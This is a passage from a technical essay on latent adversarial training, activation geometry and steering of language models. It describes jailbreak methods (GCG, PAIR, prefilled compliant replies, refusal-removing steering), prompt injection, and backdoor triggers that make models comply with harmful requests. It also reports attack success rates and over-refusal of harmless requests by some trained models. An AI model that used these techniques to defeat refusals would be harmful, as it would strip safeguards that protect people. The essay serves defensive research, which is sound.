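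The perturbation changes each token's score by $\delta^\top\gamma$, and $\|\delta\|_C$ is the standard deviation of those changes across the vocabulary. A perturbation that raises every score by the same amount has length zero, as it should, because it changes no prediction.

It is less clear that the causal inner product captures meaning. Marinov and colleagues estimated directions for 28 pairs of languages in three models. Most directions that had no language in common were almost perpendicular to each other, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. They acknowledge that the transformation can by itself make directions nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so they rely on the exceptions.

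*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes that point much more strongly. Under the same transformation, words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, though one would expect opposites to have negative values. Five invented categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced similar patterns, and so did the output vectors of an untrained model. A commenter replied that some of these plots would look much the same for any words, because the plotted words also determine the axes.

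The essay also notes that the method works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy. The difference between a dangerous request and a harmless one is hard to express that way too.

Hu and colleagues build their geometry from activations instead, so it applies at any layer. They look for "atoms", a set of directions from which a model assembles each activation by combining only a few. If the columns of a matrix $D$ are the atoms, their atomic inner product is

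$$\langle d,d'\rangle = d^\top(DD^\top)^{-1}d'$$

and the atoms are nearly perpendicular under it. Any stretch of the activations stretches the atoms too and cancels out.

They found atoms that account for 99.9% of the variation in the activations of three models. Angles between activations centred on 90° under the atomic inner product, but not under the Euclidean one. This is weak evidence about meaning, because the formula is designed to make directions perpendicular. In a later paper, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), the same group compared atoms with the basic units of meaning in an expert-made dictionary. A few atoms matched a complete unit, but most units were spread over several atoms from different layers. Limiting movement among the atoms of one layer would therefore not directly limit change in meaning.

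### Measuring the change in predictions

Another approach is to measure a perturbation by what it does to the output. If $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $q_\delta$ is the distribution under the perturbation, then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\delta) = \sum_y p_y\,\log\frac{p_y}{q_\delta(y)}$$

At δ = 0 the two distributions are equal, so the divergence is zero. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) gives a short proof that the slope of the divergence is also zero there. The slope of $\sum_y p_y\log q_\delta(y)$ at δ = 0 equals the slope of $\sum_y q_\delta(y)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The leading term of the divergence is therefore quadratic in δ.

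To find that term, start at the last layer. A small change $u$ in the final vector alters the score of token $y$ by $w_y^\top u$, where $w_y$ is the token's output vector. Only differences between these changes affect the prediction, and the quadratic term is half their variance under $p$:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,u^\top H u, \qquad H = \sum_y p_y\,(w_y-\bar w)(w_y-\bar w)^\top$$

where $\bar w$ is the average output vector under $p$. A perturbation δ at an earlier layer reaches the last one as roughly $u = J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the layers in between. Substituting this gives the formula that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use to choose steering vectors:

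$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

Rescaling the activations by $t$ divides $G$ by $t^2$, so the result stays the same.

A case with two dimensions shows how much direction matters. Suppose that a model is about to begin its reply with either "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5. Their output vectors are (2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1), and the attack is at the last layer, so $G = H$:

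$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

A perturbation of (0.1, 0) gives a KL divergence of about ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02. The perturbation (0, 0.1) has the same length but gives only ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, which is 400 times smaller.

Real models are far more uneven than this. Wang and colleagues calculated $G$ exactly at four layers of GPT-2 small and found that the most sensitive direction had tens of millions of times the effect of the least sensitive one. Most of the effect came from the equivalent of about 18 of the 768 directions at layer 3, and 131 at layer 11. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they estimated three to six directions out of 4,096, though their approximation kept only 50 directions.

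The approximation describes small perturbations. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), $G$ captures the curvature at δ = 0 exactly, but *GIF* (2026) cautions that the formula does not bound the error for perturbations of any fixed size. In the example, the formula gives a divergence of 2 for (1, 0), while the true value is 1.33. In real networks, the formula can instead underestimate the divergence, because a formula fitted at the centre of an activation plateau contains no information about where the plateau ends.

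The tests so far are mixed. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) perturbed residual streams by different amounts and found the quadratic formula strongly predictive at moderate sizes. In small artificial models, Wang and colleagues took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which their theory guarantees the KL value. Their calculated direction was still almost identical to the best one, so $G$ may be a better guide to direction than to size.

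The set of perturbations with $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta \le \kappa$ is a stretched ball, narrow in directions where the model is sensitive and long where it is not. In the example, κ = 0.005 allows a length of 0.05 along the first axis and 1 along the second. It allows any length along (−0.05, 1), which affects both tokens equally. A developer who used this set would need to limit the perturbation's size as well, because an attacker could otherwise move far enough in a supposedly harmless direction for the approximation to fail. The developer could also run the perturbed model and measure the KL divergence directly.

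### Comparing the constraints

The table lists the main candidates. In it, $h$ is the original activation, $C$ is the covariance of ordinary activations at that layer, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of activations that ordinary inputs produce.

| Constraint | Limit | Coordinate changes it survives | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$ | Rotation | Comparable attacks on different models |
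| Relative norm | $\lVert\delta\rVert \le r\lVert h\rVert$ | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Similar effects in different directions |
| Angle | Angle between $h$ and $h+\delta$ at most θ, same length | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Similar effects in different directions |
| Inverse covariance | $\delta^\top C^{-1}\delta \le c^2$ | Any invertible change | That the state still belongs to the same request |
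| Covariance | $\delta^\top C\,\delta \le c^2$, for activations of length 1 | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Protection for rarely used features |
| Change in predictions | $\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_\delta) \le \kappa$ | Any invertible change | Room for a successful attack |
| Ordinary activations | Distance from $h+\delta$ to $\mathcal{M}$ at most $r$ | Depends on the distance used | That the state still belongs to the same request |
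| Request check | Answers about the request stay the same | Any invertible change | Anything the questions leave out |

A relative norm is the simplest improvement on raw distance, and a paper can report it by giving the typical length of the activations next to ε. It makes attacks on different models easier to compare, but it doesn't measure changes in meaning. For example, a typo can move an activation by most of the activation's length without altering the request.

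Limiting the angle is nearly the same as limiting relative distance, since at a fixed length each angle corresponds to one relative distance. Fixing the length also excludes perturbations that only lengthen the activation. Such a perturbation would leave the next layer's normalised input unchanged but reduce the relative effect of everything that later layers add.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared steering by rotation with plain addition on Gemma-2-9B. Addition steered the model successfully 30% to 40% of the time but reduced performance on other tasks by 10% to 20%. Rotation preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the rotation method can turn activations only within one fixed plane, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of limiting the angle.

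The two covariance constraints sound alike, but the inverse-covariance limit allows larger perturbations along directions where activations vary more, and the covariance limit does the reverse. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another. Under the inverse-covariance limit, a perturbation of length 3 counts as 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. Under the covariance limit, it counts as 9 along the first and 3 along the second.

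The inverse version lets an attacker move furthest in directions where activations already vary most, so that the result looks ordinary. The stretched ball that Sheshadri and colleagues tried follows this idea, as does the neuron-by-neuron normalisation of Casper and colleagues, which made no clear difference to their results. Nguyen and colleagues use the direct version, computed without subtracting the mean activation. They reason that directions with large activations carry features the model often needs, so disturbing them does more damage. On Qwen2.5-14B, their measure of damage correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is good evidence that the measure tracks general ability, but a model can keep its benchmark scores while misreading a particular request.

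Distance from the set of ordinary activations would catch states unlike anything the model normally computes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, assume that such a set exists and that the later layers work less reliably the further an activation strays from it. They compared the probabilities of paired answers, such as a positive and a negative review of the same restaurant. As steering grew stronger, the preference for one answer first rose roughly in proportion and then levelled off. The probability that the model would give one of the two valid answers was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

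This pattern fits their theory, but the curves are functions of steering strength, so any other damage that grows with strength might fit them too. The constraint would also need a way to estimate the set from a finite sample. An ordinary activation can also belong to a different request. Whether some prompt can produce the state is a separate question.

A request check would test meaning more directly. The simplest version trains classifiers on unperturbed activations to recognise what a prompt asks for, then rejects any δ that changes their predictions. If the classifiers are linear, an attacker can pass each one by keeping δ perpendicular to a single direction, so twenty classifiers would constrain only 20 of 4,096 directions. A classifier can also detect information that the model has stopped using, so its prediction may stay the same after the model has begun responding to a different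 request.

### What the attack must leave alone

A limit on output change fits the idea of preserving behaviour so closely that it defeats the purpose of the attack. Suppose that a model refuses "How do I kill a person?" 99% of the time, and that we allow a KL divergence of at most 0.1 between its whole responses with and without the perturbation. If we sort the responses into refusals and answers, the divergence can only shrink. The refusal rate $q$ under attack must therefore satisfy

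$$0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{q} + 0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{1-q} \le 0.1$$

which keeps $q$ above about 87%. An attack that made the model answer 99% of the time would need a divergence of at least 4.5. No attack that usually turns refusal into compliance fits within the limit, however well it preserves the request.

Raising the limit to 4.5 or more does not help, because it allows both the attack and a perturbation that makes the model explain how to kill a Python process. Both replace a refusal with an answer, and the size of the change in output cannot distinguish them. If the limit applies only to the first token, an attacker could keep that token and change the rest of the response.

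The constraint has to apply to something the attack is not meant to change. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, do this for steering at the last layer. In one of their examples, a model completes "He is my", and the steering should change male words to female ones. Probability should move from "father" to "mother", while "friend" stays where it is. If every such pair has the same ratio of male to female probability, the divergence splits into two parts:

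$$\text{KL}_{\text{total}} = m\,\text{KL}_{\text{target}} + \text{KL}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $m$ is the total initial probability of all the paired words. The target part measures how the ratio within each pair changes, and the rest measures all other changes, counting each pair as one item. Suppose "father" falls from 54% to 6%, "mother" rises from 6% to 54%, and "friend" stays at 40%. The total is about 1.05, and all of it comes from the target part. A limit on the rest would allow this change but forbid steering that makes "friend" more likely.

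Wang and colleagues apply the same idea at earlier layers by using $G$ to choose the direction. They changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods that had changed the verbs by the same amount. Steering without $G$ typically changed other words 1.3 times as much as steering with it on GPT-2 small, 1.8 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much on Qwen3-8B. The difference was no longer significant at the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models.

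Refusal is harder to isolate than gender. Unlike "father", which has the counterpart "mother", "I can't help with that" has no counterpart among the many possible answers to a dangerous question. Once the model complies, nearly all of its words change, leaving little of the response to hold fixed.

One could instead test the model's understanding of the prompt by adding a question after it. The attacker would perturb only the activations of the original request, as in targeted latent adversarial training, and would have to satisfy

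$$\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s)\,\|\,q_\delta(\cdot\mid x,s)\big) \le \kappa \quad\text{for every question } s \text{ in a set } S$$

where $x$ is the request. A suitable question would be "Who or what does the user want to kill?" If the perturbed model replies "a Python process", the perturbation has changed the request and the check rejects it. If the reply is still "a person" but the model now gives instructions when nobody asks the extra question, the attack has changed the response and left that part of the request intact.

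Such a check requires at least one extra run of the model for each question. The attacker would also have to search for perturbations that pass, whereas projecting onto a ball needs only a length. An attacker who knows the questions can look for a δ that preserves those answers and little else, so a tester would need to hold some questions back. A model trained to refuse might decline to discuss the request at all, and its answers would then reveal little about how it had interpreted it.

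The hardest part is choosing the questions. Some jailbreaks work by changing the model's answer to "Is this request dangerous?", for instance by presenting a real request as fiction, so a check that held this answer fixed would exclude perturbations that imitate them. Without that question, though, the check could miss a perturbation that makes the model take the victim for a video game character. The model might still answer "a person" to "Who or what does the user want to kill?", even though helping would now be the right response.

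## Can any prompt produce the states that a latent attack reaches?

Probably no prompt produces exactly the states that a latent attack reaches, but an exact match is too strict a test. Even a paraphrase doesn't exactly reproduce the original prompt's activations. For safety, it matters more whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect, and nobody has settled that in general. In its simplest form, the case for latent adversarial training requires the states that real jailbreaks produce to lie inside the region that training covers, but many of them lie outside it. The case doesn't require the attacked states to be prompt-reachable, meaning that some text prompt produces them in the unmodified model.

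### Searching among impossible inputs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed attacking a model with more than real inputs, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model misbehaves, and some such inputs are practically impossible to construct. One example in the essay is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. Developers could not construct that input for training, but someone might publish the factors after the model's release.

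Christiano proposed that the adversary only has to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called these descriptions pseudo-inputs. He required that the adversary be able to find a bad one easily if any exist, and that the model still be able to behave acceptably on all of them. A wider set of descriptions makes the search easier, but it may include some that no model could handle. Christiano would exclude "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", for instance, because the failure is part of the description.

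Latent adversarial training applies the same relaxation inside the network. If part of a model checks for the factors, an adversary who can edit activations can switch the result of the check to "yes" without knowing the factors. But an adversary with no limits could also write a forbidden word into the last layer, and training the earlier layers would not help. Limiting ε and the choice of layers keeps the model's task feasible.

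Hubinger's version weights each description α by how likely it is to come true:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \max_\alpha \; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$$

Suppose a deployed model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving an input that fits a given description, and would certainly fail on such an input. The estimated risk is then 0.001. If no real input fits the description, the estimated risk is zero. The objective of latent adversarial training doesn't weight activations by how likely they are to occur, so an activation that no prompt produces counts as much as one that common jailbreaks produce. A developer may therefore give up some usefulness to fix failures that cannot occur.

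Casper and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in a footnote. They write that the mappings between layers are not typically surjective, meaning they don't reach every point in their output space, so real inputs cannot induce every latent state.

Their conclusion is right for text, but possibly for a different reason. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective. If users could enter any vectors they liked, they might be able to produce almost any activation. They can't do this with text because they can only enter the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

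### Different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, a property called injectivity. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when a model starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions, which most current models use.

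For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, the proof looks at the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

Every operation in such a transformer is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. So if the two activations differ for one setting of the weights, they differ for all settings outside such a set. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off all the layers provides that one setting, because each final activation is then just the embedding of the last token plus a vector for its position. Random starting weights therefore give different activations with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not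 move the weights to a setting where the activations are equal.

Among 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, no two produced the same last-token activation in about five billion comparisons per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 after the middle layer and 0.620 after the last.

Injectivity makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. The SIPIT algorithm tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, then keeps that token and does the same for each later position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 small. It also tolerates noise, as long as the noise at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations.

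### What steering does to reachability

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use this result to ask whether any prompt can reproduce the activations of a steered model. In their setup, someone adds the same vector $v$, scaled by a number λ, at every token position:

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i;\theta) + \lambda v$$

$F$ computes the activation at position $i$ from the token $s_i$ and the activations before it. The paper proves that, for three kinds of vector, the result almost surely matches no prompt's activations.

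Suppose $v$ is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so there are finitely many reachable activations. Shifting one of them by $\lambda v$ produces a reachable activation only if $\lambda v$ equals one of the finitely many differences between them, which has probability zero. This argument already works at the first token.

But researchers don't usually choose steering vectors at random. They often subtract the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for another, such as harmless prompts from harmful ones. This difference of means depends on the same weights as the activations, so the short argument no longer applies. Mishra and colleagues instead reuse the method of the injectivity proof. The squared distance between a steered activation and a candidate prompt's activation is again a real-analytic function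 of the weights, so they only need to find one setting of the weights where it isn't zero.

For a steered token at position $i$ and a candidate at a different position $k$, they switch off everything except the position vectors $P_i$ and $P_k$. The steered activation is then $P_i + v$ and the candidate's is $P_k$, so they match only if $v = P_k - P_i$. This requires every prompt in one set to be $k$ tokens long and every prompt in the other to be $i$ tokens long. Real sets contain prompts of various lengths, so the two activations differ. They construct similar examples for the remaining cases.

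An adversary could also choose $v$ to turn one activation into another prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues prove that the same $v$ almost surely fails to do this at the next token.

The adversary in latent adversarial training has more freedom than that, because it can choose a different $\delta_i$ for each position. It can therefore swap in the activations of a harmless question $x'$ that has as many tokens as the request $x$, by setting

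$$\delta_i = f(x')_i - f(x)_i$$

at every position. If these differences fit within the budget, the resulting state is prompt-reachable. The theorem about adversarial vectors does not rule this out. A gradient search would land exactly on such a state only by coincidence, so most of the states it finds are probably unreachable. But the ball around a request can still contain the exact activations of another.

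### How much an exact miss proves

Because prompts can only produce activations at isolated points, almost any shift, however small, leads to a point that no prompt can reach. Similarly, pixel values are whole numbers, so no image file can store a value of 128.3, though it would look the same as 128 to any viewer. The theorem by itself does not distinguish a shift that makes no noticeable difference from one that breaks the model.

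An exact match is also a stricter standard than we apply to ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity proof from activations to next-token probabilities. Two different prompts, such as "What is a way to end somebody's life?" and "How do I kill a person?", therefore almost surely give at least slightly different predictions, even if a model refuses both in the same words.

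The theorems also concern real numbers, but computers store activations with limited precision, as the same paper notes. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so if an attack adds 0.001 to an entry of 1, the computer rounds the result back to 1. A small enough perturbation therefore leaves the activation unchanged and still prompt-reachable.

Limited precision also makes some collisions between prompts unavoidable. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations at one position, so at least two of those prompts must share an activation. This count does not show which prompts collide, or whether any prompt can reach a steered state. Mishra and colleagues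 say that their theorem does not cover reduced precision, though their experimental findings also held for a model with 4-bit weights.

A more useful test would compare two distances. Suppose a latent attack succeeds at the activation $z$, and would still succeed anywhere within a distance ρ of $z$. The distance from $z$ to the nearest reachable state is

$$d(z) = \min_{x'} \|f(x') - z\|$$

If $d(z) \le \rho$, some prompt has the same effect as the latent attack. Mishra and colleagues prove that $d(z)$ is almost surely greater than zero, but not that it is greater than $\rho$, and they leave the question of closeness to future work. Stable regions around real activations might make $\rho$ large, but models tolerate less noise around artificial states, so $\rho$ could be small at the points that latent attacks find.

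### Attempts to find a matching prompt

Experiments by Mishra and colleagues give some evidence about whether a prompt can produce states close to steered ones. They steered three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, either away from refusing or towards an "evil" personality, with ten test prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations of all three models. On the steered activations, it found no match at the first token for any model or prompt.

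The theorem predicts that failure. Making the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position was more informative. The algorithm then usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with a few wrong tokens, even when they increased the steering strength. So the original token usually came closest to the steered activation at each position, but the original prompt does not produce the steered behaviour. Among the prompts that SIPIT considers, the nearest reachable state was usually too far away to have the same effect.

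Steering therefore preserved the request in the narrow sense that the original text was still the candidate that best matched the activations. This doesn't show that the model still represented the same request, because its later layers don't process activations by looking up the nearest prompt.

SIPIT only covers prompts of the same length as the original, whereas many jailbreaks add text. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. They compared the activations at the positions of the request and its answer with those of the steered model. In Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. With 32 or 64 examples, the model began to comply. In the other models, the distance increased less, but no number of examples brought the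 activations close to the steered ones.

So in Llama, text bypassed the refusal without reproducing the steered state. The growing distance is harder to interpret, because a long series of harmless examples would also change the activations that follow it. Comparing the jailbreak with harmless examples of the same length would show how much of the distance is due to the jailbreak.

In another test, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama a reply from its steered version and told it to copy the text. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones. A prompt can therefore produce the same output through different internal states, although copying reveals only what the prompt already contained.

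They also tried to reproduce the steered replies by placing up to 15 freely adjustable vectors in front of the prompt, and failed. These vectors did not have to match real tokens, so the limited vocabulary cannot explain the failure, but the search may have been too weak.

### A text attack and a steering attack on the same models

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a simple text attack that makes the model begin its reply as if complying. They used 572 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no common refusal phrase.

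| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The last model resisted the text attack completely but still failed under steering, so a successful steering attack does not imply that this text attack will work. The model might still be vulnerable to other text attacks. In the other six models, both attacks usually succeeded even though the theorem applies to them too, so the lack of an exactly matching prompt did not protect them from text attacks.

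Nonsensical replies counted as successes if they contained no refusal phrase, so the 91% may overstate how often steering produced usable harmful answers. The paper also does not compare the length of the steering vector with the budget used in training, so the vector may have gone outside the ball that the training covered.

### The containment argument

There is a simple argument for latent adversarial training that works even if nearly every state in the ball is unreachable. Suppose that a model refuses at $f(x)+\delta$ for every δ no longer than ε, where $x$ is a harmful request. Suppose also that a jailbreak $x'$ produces activations within ε of those of $x$. Then $f(x') - f(x)$ is one of the perturbations that the model already withstands, so

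$$g(f(x')) = g\big(f(x) + [f(x') - f(x)]\big) = \text{refusal}$$

The unreachable states make training harder but do not weaken this conclusion. Developers also don't need to know what the jailbreak looks like, because a single ball could cover rewordings and misspellings that nobody had thought of.

The argument holds only if the model refuses at every point in the ball, but training uses only the points that an attack finds. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against ten-step attacks and found that these models resisted attacks of the size used in training better than the original models did. This is evidence of robustness in the ball, but not proof. The distances must also come from the trained model, because training can change the layers that compute $f$.

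The jailbreak's activations must also lie inside the ball. This is hard to meet if the limit applies to each token, because the argument then fails when even one token's activations fall outside it. Measurements by David and colleagues imply that a single typo can cause this, even if the activations at all other tokens barely change.

Nikolaou and colleagues found two prompts whose last-token states were only 0.129 apart in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, well inside a ball of radius 6. This does not show that such balls usually contain other prompts, because the pair was the closest of about five billion and the two prompts may be far apart at earlier positions.

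### Tokens with no counterpart

Many jailbreaks also add tokens, which makes $f(x') - f(x)$ undefined. If the original request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 30, the attacker's δ has vectors for only 10 of the 30 positions.

Xhonneux and colleagues define two separate sets of attacks. One contains small changes, bounded by ε, to the embeddings of the existing tokens, and the other contains sequences of real tokens that an attacker appends. No appended sequence belongs to the first set, however large ε is. Xhonneux and colleagues treat protection against text attacks as an empirical question and do not derive it from the ε bound.

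Text appended after a request does not change the request's own activations, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The distance at the request's positions is therefore zero, and all of the attack's effect comes from positions that the ball does not cover.

In chat models, a few formatting tokens follow the user's message, and these are also in the original prompt. They come after the appended text, so their activations change when it is added. A latent attacker who is allowed to perturb those positions could imitate some of the appended text's effect. However, the model can also attend directly to the appended tokens while it writes its reply, and perturbing the formatting tokens does not reproduce this.

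Another solution is to add spare positions during training. *SecPO* (2026) tried this against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page. The training added ten embedding slots to each example, initialized them to common words such as "the" and "of", and adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injected instruction. None of six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B improved on training with a fixed set of text attacks. The slots represent tokens that an attacker might add, but after so few steps they may still have been close to their starting words, whereas a real attacker can use any token.

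### Does an embedding ball contain another token?

In continuous adversarial training, the ball around a token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding. Two embeddings of average length $R$ are within $\varepsilon R$ of each other only when the cosine of the angle between them is at least $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$. The table gives this threshold for the budgets that Xhonneux and colleagues used.

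| Budget as a share of $R$ | Lowest cosine that fits | Largest angle that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9988 | 2.9° |
| 0.075 | 0.9972 | 4.3° |
| 0.1 | 0.9950 | 5.7° |
| 0.3 | 0.9550 | 17.3° |

Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41$R$ apart, 28 times the smallest budget. A ball of that size can contain another token only if the two embeddings are nearly parallel, or if both are much shorter than average and so close to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues do not report the distances between tokens in their models, so we cannot say how many of their balls contained no other token. If this is true of the ball at every position of a prompt, the balls cover only the original prompt, and the containment argument gives no reason to expect protection against any other text.

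*MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally do not correspond to any token. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that attacks with no limit on perturbation size produce embeddings that lie outside the range of ordinary embeddings and do not match words. These findings leave open whether a real token lies near the perturbed embedding.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) comes closer to comparing $d(z)$ with ρ. It searches for an embedding that keeps a reasoning model from finishing, then replaces the embedding with the nearest real tokens. The attack consistently failed after this replacement. The distance to the real tokens was often larger than the change the attack could tolerate, so in those cases $d(z)$ was greater than ρ, at least for the nearest tokens.

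*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) also starts with continuous embeddings, but adds a penalty that keeps the search near usable ones. The search produced real tokens that worked as text attacks on Llama 2 and four other open models. So a failure to convert one embedding into text does not show that no text attack exists, because the search may have stopped unusually far from any token.

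### A theory that avoids both obstacles

The containment argument therefore cannot fully explain why training against attacks on embeddings would protect a model against attacks in text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the reason as unknown and offers the first theoretical analysis. It studies a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer, which reads several examples of a numerical relationship and predicts the next value. During training, an attacker may move the embedding of each example by up to ε. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under a later attack on its inputs, and the bound falls as ε grows.

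Their later attack stands in for jailbreaks that append text, but it differs from them in two ways. Its inputs are vectors of real numbers, so an attacker can change them by any small amount, which is impossible with words. The attack also changes the last few examples instead of adding new ones, so every changed input has a counterpart in the original.

In this setting, containment is possible again. If $W$ is the matrix that turns inputs into embeddings, an input change $u$ becomes an embedding change $Wu$, whose length is at most $\sigma_{\max}\|u\|$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. When $\sigma_{\max}\|u\| \le \varepsilon$, the input attack lies inside the ball used in training, so a larger $\varepsilon$ covers more input attacks. In a real prompt, the embedding of a replacement word may be far outside the ball, and an added word has no original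 embedding to center a ball on. If continuous training still helps against these changes, it probably changes some mechanism that text attacks and embedding attacks both rely on.

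## Does training against latent perturbations protect against text attacks?

Training against latent perturbations usually makes a chat model much harder to jailbreak with text, even when the training includes no text attacks. The protection varies with the model and the type of attack, and some of it comes from the refusal examples rather than the perturbations. Many of the trained models become less useful, and some refuse harmless requests. Perturbations that change a request's meaning could cause these refusals, but experiments so far provide at least as much evidence that narrow training data is the cause.

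Defenders of these methods can argue that ε is only a training setting. On that view, a refusal at a state that no prompt comes near does no harm, and training there matters only because it changes what the model does at states that prompts do produce. If jailbreaks and latent attacks both work by weakening the same internal refusal signal, a model that learns to refuse without relying on that signal will resist both, whatever the perturbed activations meant. Judged by its behavior on prompts, the model that resisted a text attack but failed under steering still counts as a partial success.

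### Attacks and triggers absent from training

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on failures that its training examples did not include. They implanted eight hidden triggers in each model, then trained it further on clean data with latent attacks, input attacks, or random latent perturbations. In the text experiments, the input attacks perturbed token embeddings, so none of the models trained on adversarial text.

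LAT's clearest gains were in image classification, where it produced all of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to those attacks. The gains were much smaller for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. On adversarial passages written by people, LAT improved the overall trade-off by only about 1% more than training against embedding attacks did.

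Results were mixed for removing triggers from Llama 2, where each trigger was a keyword that made the model produce a nonsense string. LAT removed the triggers better than training against embedding attacks when the clean data came from one set of conversations, but worse when it came from another. In some runs, further training made the triggers stronger. This happened with all three methods, including random perturbations, so the perturbations don't have to be adversarial to cause it. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks in this study.

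Sheshadri and colleagues later removed triggers more reliably with targeted attacks. They used five models, in each of which other researchers had hidden a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. When prompts contained the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", one model's responses scored −10.1 before further training, −4.3 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 2.5 when that training included latent attacks. Latent attacks helped with all five triggers, although the attacks were designed without knowledge of the triggers.

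The attacker did know what kind of behaviour to look for, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study by Casper and colleagues. In that study, the attacker tried to raise the loss on ordinary text, and a perturbation that does this is unlikely to activate whatever produces a particular nonsense string.

### Embedding attacks and jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether CAT and its variant CAPO protect chat models against jailbreaks. Their attacks included GCG and PAIR, which are both common in this literature. GCG searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies. They tested each attack on 40 requests.

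CAPO reduced the number of successful GCG attacks from 28 to 7 on Gemma, and from 10 to none on Phi-3-mini. To find out whether the perturbations were responsible, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training without them. GCG then succeeded 27 times on Gemma and 11 times on Phi-3-mini, so in this setup the refusal examples alone gave almost no protection against GCG.

Training didn't need the worst perturbations in the ball to protect against GCG. When the latent attack used in training took one large step instead of ten small ones, GCG succeeded on 3 of the 40 requests for Gemma, compared with 7 after training with the ten-step attack, though that difference could be chance.

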